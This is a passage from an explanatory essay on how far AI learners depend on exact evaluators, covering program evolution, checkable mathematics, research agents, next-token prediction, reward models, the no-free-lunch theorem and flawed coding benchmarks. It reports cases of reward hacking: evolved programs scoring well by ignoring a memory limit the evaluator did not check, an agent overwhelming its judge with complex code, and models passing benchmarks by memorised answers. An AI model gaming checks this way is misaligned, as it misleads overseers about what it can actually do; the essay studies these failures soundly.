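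*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a simple case in which researchers used an open-source system of the same kind to evolve rules for which parts of a text a language model should keep in a limited memory. Two of four runs scored 95.6, the same as a model with no limit, because the programs ignored the limit and the evaluator didn't check how much they kept. The researchers added the check, corrected the programs and retested them.

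*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a separate AI agent to inspect every program that passes evaluation. The agent bars programs it suspects of cheating from becoming parents, to keep any one of them from taking over the population.

When an exact check exists, researchers can search with a rough score and apply the check at the end. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this for the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying matrices by the best method grows with their size. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searched for the lowest possible upper bound on this exponent. The researchers then recalculated the bound in exact fractions, so that rounding errors couldn't affect it.

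AlphaEvolve's record doesn't show that its success comes mostly from evolution. According to *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), asking a language model for many independent solutions can often match evolutionary search while generating far less text. Human advice can also improve AlphaEvolve's results. When Georgiev and colleagues told it that a construction of a certain size was possible, it immediately did better and eventually reached that size.

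The successes also come from problems that suit the method. Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* tells AlphaEvolve customers to ask whether they can measure a solution's performance, typically within a few minutes. AlphaEvolve's results are therefore good evidence of what a learner can do with a reliable evaluator, but not of what happens without one.

### Checkable mathematics and open research questions

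Some of the fastest progress has been in mathematics with checkable answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI acknowledges that results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, people must check that the formal statement means what they intended and decide whether the result matters.

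AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results like conference submissions.

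The agents did all the engineering, including fixing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with reasonable ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

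The agents did have a kind of score from AI reviewers that assessed their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance and flagged many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they can't tell whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

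Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Open research differs from a maths problem in length and kind, so the missing check may not be the cause of the failure. The contrast within each project is better evidence, because the agents succeeded at steps where a program either ran or crashed but failed at deciding which experiments would settle the question.

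### Next-word prediction

The best evidence against the argument is the first stage of language model training, in which models learn to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Few people want such predictions for their own sake, so the score is a crude proxy for a useful assistant. Yet this training produced abilities that nobody scored directly. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt, and it got about 80% of three-digit additions right. Fewer than 1% of the sums they tested appeared in its training text.

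A defender of the argument can reply that the proxy is crude but the score is unusually good. If the model gives probability q to the token that comes next, its loss is −log q. Suppose "sat" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "slept" follows it 30%. A model that gives "sat" a probability of 50% and "slept" the rest has an average loss of 0.69. If it gives "sat" 70%, the loss falls to its minimum of 0.61, and at 99% it rises to 1.39. The model does best by giving the true probabilities, and it can't lower its loss with a trick phrase because it doesn't write the text it has to predict.

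The score is also smooth, and it gives the learner a separate correction for every token, whereas a verifier gives one mark for a whole answer. To keep reducing the loss, the model has to learn whatever helps it predict the text, including addition when the text contains sums. Large networks rarely get stuck at poor local optima, so they can improve a great deal by following the gradient. Learning backgammon by self-play was similar, in that features of the game seem to have made up for a very crude learner.

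The proxy fails where likely text and good text differ. A model that predicts what people write will sometimes repeat their mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful. Developers have since reduced such errors, partly by training models further with other scores.

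Even after this reply, the critic has a good point. Someone could have checked in advance that next-word prediction has a smooth and exact score, but those properties don't imply that training on it would teach a network to add or translate. If we call a score good only after it has worked, no success can ever count against the argument. We can use the argument to predict when a learner will improve its score, but it is a much weaker guide to which other abilities the learner will gain.

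### Gains without an exact check

Researchers have also improved models on tasks with no exact check. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained models on example answers and then against a reward model based on people's preferences. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to the original GPT-3's, though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger.

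Rubrics can help in a similar way. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave a judge model a rubric for each question instead of asking it for one overall rating. This raised scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to about 30% in relative terms compared with training on overall ratings.

It is easier to decide whether an answer tells a patient to call an ambulance than to decide how good the answer is. A rubric divides a vague judgement into smaller ones with clearer tests, much as Simon's architect does when designing a house. Training can still work when the judge makes many mistakes, provided that it favours better answers on average and the model can't exploit its errors. If this explains the gains, they fit the argument, but they refute any version of it that requires an exact or nearly perfect score.

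It is less clear how far such gains can go. HealthBench is itself a rubric that a model applies, so higher scores may partly reflect skill at satisfying rubrics. Learners can also exploit judges. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to overwhelm its judge with strings of increasingly complex code, until the researchers added a check on style.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The no-free-lunch theorem can look like a proof that no general-purpose learner could work. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. They proved that any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well on average over all these assignments:

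Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the methods, m is the number of tests, d is the list of scores they find, and the sum runs over every possible scoring rule f.

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible scoring rules. One method tests A and then B. Another tests A, then B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. Both methods find a candidate that scores 1 within two tests under six of the eight rules. A's score doesn't help choose between B and C, because B and C each score 1 under two of the four rules consistent with it.

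The theorem is correct, but real problems aren't a random sample of all possible scoring rules. There are 2^1,048,576 rules that assign a score of 0 or 1 to each twenty-bit string, and programs up to a thousand bits long can express fewer than 2^1,001 of them. Nearly all the rest, like the two-knob box with its readings shuffled, have no pattern that a short program could capture.

The theorem therefore supports Minsky's claim that a learner needs a problem with a structure that makes good results a guide to other good results. But it can't show which real problems have such a structure. The success of neural networks suggests that language and images have a lot of it.

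### Success is also a score

Claims of progress usually rest on benchmarks, which can be wrong in the same ways as training scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a well-known set of 500 software repair tasks. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them.

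In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One task required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not requested in the description.

These rates don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

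Some models could pass flawed tests because the answers were in their training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair or details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The benchmark could therefore underrate a model that wrote a correct repair and overrate a model that remembered the expected repair.

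OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which pass rates rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. Mathematics benchmarks have had the same problem. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the questions in its FrontierMath benchmark.

Flawed benchmarks make the size of the gains uncertain, but some successes don't depend on benchmarks. Anyone can count the multiplications in AlphaEvolve's matrix method and check that it gives the right product. There is less evidence that AI progresses more slowly on uncheckable tasks, because few people have measured that progress, and one careful attempt took expert graders days for each paper.
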